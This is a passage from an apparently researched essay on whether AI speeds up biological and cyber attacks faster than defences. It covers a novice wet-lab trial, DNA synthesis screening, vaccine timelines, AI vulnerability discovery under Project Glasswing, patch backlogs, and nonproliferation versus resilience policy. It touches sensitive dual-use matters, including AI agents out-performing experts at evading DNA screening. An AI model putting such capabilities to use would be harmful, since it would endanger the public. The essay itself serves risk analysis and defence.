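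Lambert's conclusion about April has a different weakness. Selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, they would have had no such head start. The weeks after GLM-5.3's release may have been quiet because such models are less dangerous than people feared, or because the head start helped defenders prepare.

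## Does AI shorten the path to a biological attack?

AI has less to speed up in biology than in software, because it cannot make cells grow faster. Someone growing cells or bacteria has to wait days to find out whether an experiment worked, and may not be able to tell what went wrong. When a software exploit fails, its author can change a line of code and run it again within seconds.

### The stages of an attack

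An attacker first has to want to carry out a biological attack, then learn how, get the materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent.

| Stage | Main limits | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Few people want to kill at random | Little |
| Information | Knowledge | A great deal |
| Materials | Money, suppliers and their checks on customers | Some of the planning |
| Laboratory work | Practice, equipment, waiting for experiments | Advice when an experiment fails |
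| Release | Practice, and the difficulty of testing in secret | Some of the planning |

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people who want to commit terrorism rarely also have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. There has been at least one exception. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that AI could give biological expertise to many people who have only the motive.

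AI is already strong at the information stage. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped write a test of 322 questions about why virology experiments go wrong, which a search engine does not answer. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities in 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores of 55% to 61% for later models working alone. But biology novices who used AI to take the test scored only 28%, so they missed many questions that the models could answer alone.

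### Money and intent without success

Aum Shinrikyo, the religious group that attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin in 1995, had tried biological weapons first. It had followers with scientific training, its own laboratories and far more money than most terrorist groups. From 1990 it made several attempts to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax, and none of them is known to have hurt anyone. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo, but the bacteria were a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The group had more success with chemical weapons and killed people with sarin in 1994 and 1995.

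A chatbot might not have prevented the practical errors that Aum's members made, but it might have caught some of their errors of knowledge by acting as a patient expert adviser. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told TIME that lack of access to the right expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the AI models ran without the filters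 that normally block dangerous biological questions.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists taken before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report that the average forecast for completing the core sequence was 27% with AI and 12% without it. The sequence turned out to be much harder than the forecasters thought, and AI did not visibly make it easier.

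Nine successes are too few to settle the question, though. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would succeed without AI, the best estimate is that 14.2% would succeed with it, with a plausible range of 7.4% to 26.2%. The results are consistent with AI making novices somewhat less likely to succeed, making no difference, or more than doubling their chance of success. A tripling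 is unlikely, and a tenfold increase is extremely unlikely.

A simple calculation converts the trial's ratios into the average time needed to master a task. Suppose a novice has a constant 10% chance of mastering the task in each eight-week period. On average, he needs ten periods, or 80 weeks. Dividing 80 weeks by each ratio gives the average time with AI.

| Effect of AI on the chance of success | Average time to master the task |
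|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end of the interval) | 108 weeks |
| 1 (no effect) | 80 weeks |
| 1.42 (best estimate) | 56 weeks |
| 2.62 (high end of the interval) | 31 weeks |

Real novices would learn from their failures, so the true times would probably be shorter in every row. Still, even the time in the last row is much longer than the hours a model now takes to turn some software patches into exploits.

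In the trial, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, with no significant difference in time on the other tasks. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, which suggests AI helped people get started even when they did not finish.

A real attacker would have had more to do than the participants, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project.

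### Would newer models help more?

The participants used models from mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread the participants' conversations for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models often misled participants with wrong advice, and that 2026 models answer more accurately. Better models should lead to more successes if bad advice caused many of the failures, but they will help less if the cause was poor manual skill.

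Researchers disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill protects against a biological attack. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing many times. She argues that published instructions have been available for decades, so finding them was never the hard part. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is a weak safeguard.

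The trial's results partly support both sides. Of the novices who had only the internet, 55% managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on practised observation and manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, so people can evidently learn some of this practical skill from videos. But more than nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the core sequence, even with free materials and a well-equipped laboratory.

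AI helps novices far more with computer-based biology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. According to the review, people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer. This is worrying because they are also closer to being able to carry out an attack. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much AI helps them.

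No one has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recalls that AI began to outperform experts on biology tests in early 2025. The trial took place that summer, but by the time its results came out in February 2026, developers had replaced most of the models it used. Laboratory evidence will keep lagging behind current models unless trials become much faster.

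### What the developers' thresholds mean

Developers have to choose their safeguards before this kind of evidence exists. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but was acting as a precaution. Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier because it could not rule out a similar danger.

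Hong's participants had access to Claude Opus 4. The results do not show that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious, because the interval includes the possibility that AI more than doubled success at a typical task. But they illustrate how large the gap can be between being unable to rule out an effect and showing that it occurs.

Anthropic judged more recently that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reaches its threshold for known biological or chemical weapons but not its separate threshold for novel ones. A model reaches the first threshold if Anthropic believes that the model, without safeguards, could substantially help someone trying to make an existing weapon, or if Anthropic can no longer confidently rule this out. The model then needs stronger protection against misuse and theft.

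The threshold does not show that a person with the model could complete an attack, and it does not measure how many people want to try. Developers' tests mostly score written answers and plans. In one of Anthropic's tests, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and nobody had to carry one out.

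Falling short of the threshold for novel weapons is only partly reassuring, because a known pathogen could still cause a catastrophe. New pathogens may also be more likely to come from models trained on genetic data than from general chatbots. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, though the researchers still had to build and test them in a laboratory.

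In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis, says that some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. Such laboratories already have equipment, materials and trained staff, so good advice could save them more time than it would save a novice. The article also quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, who thinks chatbots have so far had a relatively limited effect on the overall risk.

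### Twenty-five years of screening

Defenders can also act when an attacker tries to get materials. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening protects people before anyone knows that an attack is coming.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists demonstrated the danger by making poliovirus from synthetic DNA, long before binding rules existed.

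| Year | Years from 2002 | Step in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7 | An industry group introduces voluntary screening |
| 2010 | 8 | First government guidance |
| 2024 | 22 | Framework tied to federal research funding |
| 2025 | 23 | President Trump orders agencies to revise or replace it |
| 2026 | 24 | New policy with checks and penalties |
| 2027 | 25 | New policy due in full force |

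The dates for 2009 and 2010 come from EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Under the policy, a government standards agency will test the screening software, and researchers who buy from an uncertified supplier can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

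Even in 2027 the rules will cover only buyers with federal research money. Private companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen, and an attacker is most likely to resemble one of these buyers. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, as do the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who signed an open letter in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

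An American screening law would still leave gaps abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and warns that customers could send their orders to whichever country checks least. But Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if foreign suppliers had to screen orders to sell to Americans, many might do so everywhere, even without a treaty.

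Screening also has to improve as AI does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median expert at evading screening in a test. A list of dangerous sequences that is adequate in 2026 may miss designs from later models.

There is no public record of anyone using synthetic DNA in an attack during these 24 years, so the slow response has apparently caused no deaths so far. But this may be more because the laboratory work is difficult and few people want to attempt it than because of screening.

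### From outbreak to vaccine

If an attack succeeds, doctors and laboratories have to notice it, identify the pathogen and find a way to protect people. COVID-19 shows how long this can take. The earliest known patients fell ill in December 2019, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine 65 days later. Britain authorised a vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the genome appeared.

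That was extremely fast by historical standards, but people weren't protected until they received doses. By November 2021, about 22 months after scientists published the virus's genome, about half of the world's people had received a first dose, but under 10% had in the poorest countries.

In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic pathogen. For COVID-19, that would have meant having a vaccine ready by 20 April 2020. Between that date and 2 December, when the UK authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, confirmed deaths worldwide rose from under 200,000 to about 1.5 million.

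Designing the vaccine took only days in 2020, so a faster design would have saved little time. Most of the 326 days went on testing it and preparing to manufacture it. Scientists also had a head start from years of research on related coronaviruses. The 100-day plan depends on doing similar work in advance for other families of viruses. A vaccine against an artificial pathogen, or one from a neglected family, could take much longer.

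Time matters so much because infections multiply. Suppose there are 1,000 cases when scientists identify a virus, and cases double every 20 days. There would be 32,000 cases after 100 days and about 81 million after 326 days, if nobody changed their behaviour. Better disease surveillance, such as looking for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage, would also save time. Starting the response 40 days earlier, or two doublings, would mean a quarter as many cases on the day the vaccine is ready.

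These figures apply only to diseases that spread between people. Anthrax does not, and after an anthrax attack people most urgently need medicines that governments have already stockpiled.

### Two clocks

When a software patch is released, attackers and users learn of the flaw on the same day, but a biological attacker prepares in secret. Suppose AI cuts a group's preparation from three years to two. Two years would be plenty of time to develop a vaccine, but defenders would not know that one was needed or which pathogen it should target. They could start work only when people fell ill, or later if doctors mistook the outbreak for a natural one. Investigators did not establish that Aum had sprayed anthrax until years afterwards.

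The length of the attacker's preparations therefore makes almost no difference to defences that depend on knowing the pathogen. If a vaccine takes 326 days, people are exposed for at least that long after doctors identify the disease, whether the attacker prepared for three years or two. A shorter path could still bring the first successful attack sooner, and more groups might finish before they run out of money, make a fatal mistake or attract the police.

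Some defences work against many pathogens and can be ready in advance, including DNA screening, stored protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. Defenders can put these in place during the attacker's three years of preparation, so if AI shortens that preparation by a year, defenders have a year less to do it. But American DNA screening took more than two decades to reach its present, partial form, so even the full three years would not have been enough to get it ready.

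## Can defenders speed up as much as attackers?

Software defenders can use the same kinds of AI model as attackers, and sometimes get them first. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix, tests it, releases it and installs it on the machines at risk. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than installing fixes.

### From finding a flaw to releasing the fix

In the best case, defenders find a flaw before any user is exposed to it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it before releasing the code.

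AI can also write fixes. Anthropic reported on 22 May 2026 that customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool that uses its model Opus 4.7 to scan a company's code and propose repairs. These companies were repairing their own code, so they could approve the changes themselves. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and modify, often depend on volunteers. Serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview finds in these projects take two weeks to patch on average.

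Testing patches is harder to speed up. A patch can break other software, so a company may try it on a few machines and then wait for a "change window", an agreed time when staff may alter a live system. AI can run tests faster, but it cannot free up a machine that people need to keep running.

Release schedules are easier to change. Mozilla has moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates for Firefox. If programmers finish fixes at random times, a fix waits an average of two weeks when releases come every four weeks, and three and a half days when they come weekly. Attackers can study the fix in Firefox's public code during that wait.

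### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Its partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026). The project began with about 50 partners and later added around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power, water and healthcare sectors, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

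After a month, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 400 of these in its own systems, along with 1,600 less severe bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published figures for each stage of the work. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the number of reports and fixes in May. Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity (2026) checked the figures again for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

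| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | Nearly five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

Anthropic's list of individual flaws shows 202 later fixes, but Anthropic claims 421 on its dashboard, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. On either figure, disclosures outpaced fixes. The number of reported flaws waiting for a fix rose from about 1,500 to between 1,900 and 2,100, even after leaving out 247 reports that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

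In May, Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. By Garrity's count, that period was over or nearly over for every flaw reported by 22 May. Yet even 421 fixes would cover only about a quarter of those 1,596 reports.

An even larger backlog built up before disclosure. About nine in ten of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer, because people first have to check that each one is real and write a report. When reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, 91% were real but only 62% were that severe. Many of the unreported findings may be minor or mistaken, so the backlog is less alarming than its size makes it seem.

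The maintainers were already overloaded. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs of reports have forced the closure of some bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. One belonged to curl, whose code Mythos Preview had also examined.

Reporting more slowly leaves flaws open for longer, and someone else's model may find them in that time. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at about the time of Garrity's count, and the release ended much of the defenders' head start. By then, Anthropic could show at most a few hundred fixes from its open-source scan. The partners probably did better, since they have paid staff and control their own code. Palo Alto Networks, for example, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release.

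In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier was suspicious of how few flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was withholding details. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, but that does not explain why its own totals are inconsistent.

### How long installation takes

Once a patch exists, the speed of defence depends on how quickly organisations install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in the latest edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. The 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier.

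AI-written exploits and Project Glasswing cannot explain this decline. The data end in October 2025, and Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that they predate the latest frontier models. Verizon attributes the decline to the growing number of flaws. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

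Synack (2026), a security-testing company, reports the opposite trend. Its customers' average time to fix a flaw fell by 47% in 2025. One reason for the difference is that companies that pay for regular security testing probably take patching more seriously than most. Another is that Synack counted weaknesses its testers found in customers' systems, and these often differ from the flaws on CISA's list.

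The average time to fix a flaw can also mislead because it normally leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. Suppose a company patches 70 machines in 10 days and another 30 in 80 days. The average is 31 days. The next year it patches 70 machines in 10 days and 10 in 80 days, and never patches the other 20. The average falls to about 19 days, although the company is less safe.

*The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), by the security company Qualys, shows this effect in real data. Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, each covering one flaw on one machine.

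| Measure | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from detection to fix, fixed cases only | 32.0 days | 23.6 days |
| Median time from detection to fix, fixed cases only | 9 days | 9 days |
| Share fixed by the end of the study | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Share still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% |

The median of nine days is much shorter than Verizon's 43, probably because a company hasn't fully patched a flaw until it has fixed the last affected machine. Attackers look for that last machine, so the longer figure is the better guide to a company's exposure.

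Part of the rise from 27% to 35% may come from how Qualys counted. On the day CISA listed the flaw, about 80% of cases were open in the earlier year and 86% in the later one, so most of the rise was already present that day. Rapid7 found that CISA listed flaws sooner after disclosure in 2025, which gave companies less time to patch before Qualys started counting. Verizon's 43-day figure should not have this problem, because it appears to be measured from when a company detects the flaw.

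Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, repeats Verizon's suggestion that patching may have a "speed of light", a limit set by human checks, change windows and approvals. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its records show companies patching faster for two years before the latest setback, which suggests that any limit can change. But they also show the workload growing by 78% in the latest year, and few companies could hire people at that rate.

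Defenders can fix the flaws that attackers are most likely to exploit first. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 new flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter of 2026, double the number a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited flaws stayed at about 40. A company that could predict which flaws would be exploited would have a manageable number to fix urgently. But Mythos Preview's success in exploiting a low-rated Windows flaw suggests that prediction may get harder.

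A rough calculation shows how much installation matters. Suppose a fix takes 14 days to write, waits 14 days for a monthly release and takes 43 days to install everywhere, for a total of 71 days. If AI cuts the writing to one day and weekly releases cut the wait to 3.5 days, the total is still 47.5 days, and installation takes up about nine-tenths of that time.

### When more investment favours the defender

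AI lets both sides do more work for the same money, as if both had larger budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask which side benefits when both invest more. They write the attacker's expected success as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. If the defender always invests R times as much as the attacker, the attacker's success is

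F(D/R, D)

For attacks that use undiscovered software flaws, their model suggests that this number rises at first and later falls as D grows, a pattern they call "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

A wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it much more than twice as useful. Similarly, attackers with small budgets benefit from software flaws the defender has missed, but a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who invests enough can find nearly all of them.

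Here is a simplified example. A program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share, p, independently of each other. Defenders fix every flaw they find. The number that attackers can use against an up-to-date machine is then, on average,

100 × p × (1 − p)

A machine that nobody updates is in a different position. Attackers can use the flaws they found themselves and also those they learn about from the patches. If they can turn every patch into an exploit, the number is

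100 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws, updated machine | Usable flaws, machine never updated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |

More investment in finding software flaws eventually protects machines that are kept updated, because defenders can run out of flaws to find in a program. But it makes machines that nobody patches steadily less safe, and more searching does not reduce their number.

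Even for the updated machine, the defender has to be very thorough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), object that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, and they think attackers have the advantage in critical infrastructure. In the example, if each side finds 99% of the flaws, attackers still have a 63% chance of finding at least one they can use. If each side finds 99.9%, the chance is about 10%.

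The example probably makes the defender's job look too hard, because two similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws. In Glasswing, developers had patched 18 of the flaws on Anthropic's list before Anthropic reported them, which is a little evidence of such overlap. But the example also makes the job look too easy, because real programs keep changing, and new features and some fixes introduce new flaws.

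Nobody knows how close any large program is to running out of flaws to find. Anthropic's total of possible open-source flaws grew by only 14% between May and Garrity's count. Mythos Preview may have been finding fewer new flaws, or Anthropic may have scanned less because it already had more findings than people could check.

The balance also depends on choices defenders can still make. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considers finding ways to shift the balance towards defence more useful than working out which side is ahead. In the table, moving a machine from the last column to the middle one does more good than finding more flaws.

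### The precedent of earlier bug-finding tools

Defenders have adapted to automated bug-finding before. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point to fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Symbolic execution engines work out mathematically which inputs would cause a fault. For years, both kinds of tool have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download the tools.

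These tools ended up helping defenders more than attackers. The security industry paid for much of their development, and defenders could use them more effectively because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that since software survived that change without extraordinary government restrictions, it may survive better AI models too.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions in computer security were neither smooth nor painless. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset" for a time. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government help with security might have reduced the harm.

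The fuzzing precedent is strongest for finding flaws in well-maintained programs. A fuzzer typically produces a crash and leaves a person to work out how to exploit it, whereas Mythos Preview can often find the flaw and work out the exploit. Defenders may therefore have less time to adapt than they had when fuzzers arrived.

### Hospitals, schools and industrial systems

Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. Murphy and Stone call organisations with weak security "trailing-edge", and argue that theories of attack and defence describe them poorly because such organisations do not invest more when attackers do. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof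 of identity besides a password.

Many of these organisations have been safe mainly because attacking them was not worth the effort. Suppose a criminal expects to make $2,000 from attacking a small school, but leaves it alone because the attack would take $5,000 worth of skilled work. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the school's defences have not changed.

A school can avoid some patching work by using online services that their makers update centrally. This only partly solves the problem for a hospital, which also has scanners and other equipment on its premises. Staff may be unable to update a scanner until its manufacturer supplies a patch, as happened with some NHS scanners during WannaCry, and they cannot restart it while a patient is inside.

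Industrial systems can be even slower. A chemical plant, for example, might stop for maintenance once a year and install patches only then, so a new patch would wait six months on average. If AI cut the time to write the patch from two weeks to one day, the plant's total response time would fall from about 197 days to 184.

Such organisations need defences that work before a patch arrives. Qualys recommends isolating vulnerable machines or using "virtual patches", which are rules that block an attack without changing the faulty program. A hospital can put a scanner behind a firewall without waiting for the manufacturer, and a plant can disconnect its control system from the office network. But suppliers and maintenance staff may need remote access to this equipment, and an attacker who takes over one of their computers could get in the same way.

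## Should policy slow AI, limit its spread or strengthen defences?

Hospitals and factories need time to put such defences in place. Governments could try to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from attackers, or use the months before a capability spreads to prepare for it. They could also slow the development of the most capable models, so that each new danger arrives later.

### Keeping dangerous AI away from attackers

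*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, makes the fullest case for nonproliferation. It argues that a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but that governments should restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure meets both conditions for restriction. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a virus, and power and water companies often run software they cannot patch, sometimes because its developer has gone out of business.

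They would control the chips that run AI, the weights of dangerous models, and public access to those models. Chip sellers would need a licence and would have to report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also check its own location by exchanging signals with computers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the other computer. A chip that had left its permitted country could then switch itself off.

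To protect model weights, companies would vet their staff and give very few of them access. These measures are meant to stop terrorists and employees who believe in releasing weights freely, not a superpower's spies. Keeping those spies out could take years and would drive away the many Chinese researchers who work at American companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a public release of dangerous weights worse than theft by a rival state, because a release gives them to everyone permanently. They propose an international agreement not to release any model that matches an expert virologist.

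To limit access, developers would check customers' identities, filter questions and answers, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. A verified virologist could then get answers that an anonymous user could not.

Rivals have cooperated on this kind of control before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them.

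### A target that keeps getting cheaper

Toner agrees that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe and that society is not ready. But she rejects indefinite nonproliferation because a policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover everyone who can afford that capability, and their number keeps growing. A policy aimed at the frontier only has to cover the few companies that train the largest models at any given time.

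She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

The number of AI developers to watch can also grow quickly. By 2024, four years after OpenAI released its early language model GPT-3, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 did, according to Bernardi and colleagues.

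The proposed limit on AI virologists is set at a fixed level of capability. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as virologists on a troubleshooting test. Open models have generally trailed closed ones by less than a year, so some have probably reached that score by now. Governments could set the limit higher, at models that can reliably guide laboratory work, but they would have to agree on it before an open model reached that level.

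Toner is more hopeful about chip controls aimed at the frontier. They cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they could limit how many organisations can build the huge computing clusters needed to train the next frontier model.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object to what enforcing limits on AI would require. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. As open models improved, a government determined to contain a capability would have to restrict open weights, license new models and perhaps limit paid access. They compare this with the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals hide their messages. Courts and later administrations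 rolled back those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

This objection is strong against permanent controls but much weaker against short ones. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Toner favours keeping new frontier models private for a while. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, she finds that many only want to delay open releases by a year or two. The main dispute is over what happens after such a delay. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the controls to continue, whereas Toner wants defences to be ready by the time the capability spreads.

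### Preparing during the delay

Toner gives examples of how society could use the adaptation buffer. Governments could help infrastructure operators rework their security, and could plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Security companies could build the abilities of new models into widely used products before attackers had those abilities. For biology, she suggests DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. She is not an expert in either field and offers these examples to give a rough idea of how much work is needed.

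Bernardi and colleagues classify defensive measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI less likely. Defence stops that use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage if harm occurs anyway. They apply this to a criminal who uses AI-written emails to steal documents from an arms manufacturer and sells them to a foreign state.

To avoid the attack, the manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government could make prosecution more likely. To defend against emails that still arrive, the manufacturer could train staff to recognise them and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. To limit the damage from a break-in, it could keep false documents among the real ones, so the buyer would not know which to trust. The government could also discourage engineers from working for the foreign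 state, since copying a weapon often takes knowledge that nobody has written down.

These measures reinforce each other, because

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose criminals attack a company 100 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and take $400,000 with each success. The expected loss is $2 million a year. If avoidance halves the number of attacks, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the loss from each success, the expected loss falls to $250,000. AI would then have to multiply the number of attacks by eight to bring it back to $2 million.

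Defences against deceptive emails work whether the model that wrote them was closed, open or stolen. They also don't restrict legitimate uses of AI, whereas a model that refuses to discuss virology also refuses medical students. But remedying harm after it happens works much better for some harms than for others. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests insurance for people who lose money to deceptive emails, but nothing comparable could undo a pandemic.

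AI Resilience offers road safety as a precedent. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving brought road deaths down from around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. But cars had been killing people for decades by then, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may leave society less time to adapt.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience is also less brittle than nonproliferation. A country that relies on restricting access will leave its organisations unprepared if a breakthrough makes dangerous models cheap to train. Defences spread across thousands of organisations would not all fail at once. They want the government to fund AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and to reward people who report flaws outside the technology industry.

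They also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. This weakens their case, because if the American government is too gridlocked to build resilience, recommending it will not protect anyone soon. But a gridlocked government would also struggle to inspect data centres and track millions of chips, which supports their case.

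### Slowing the frontier

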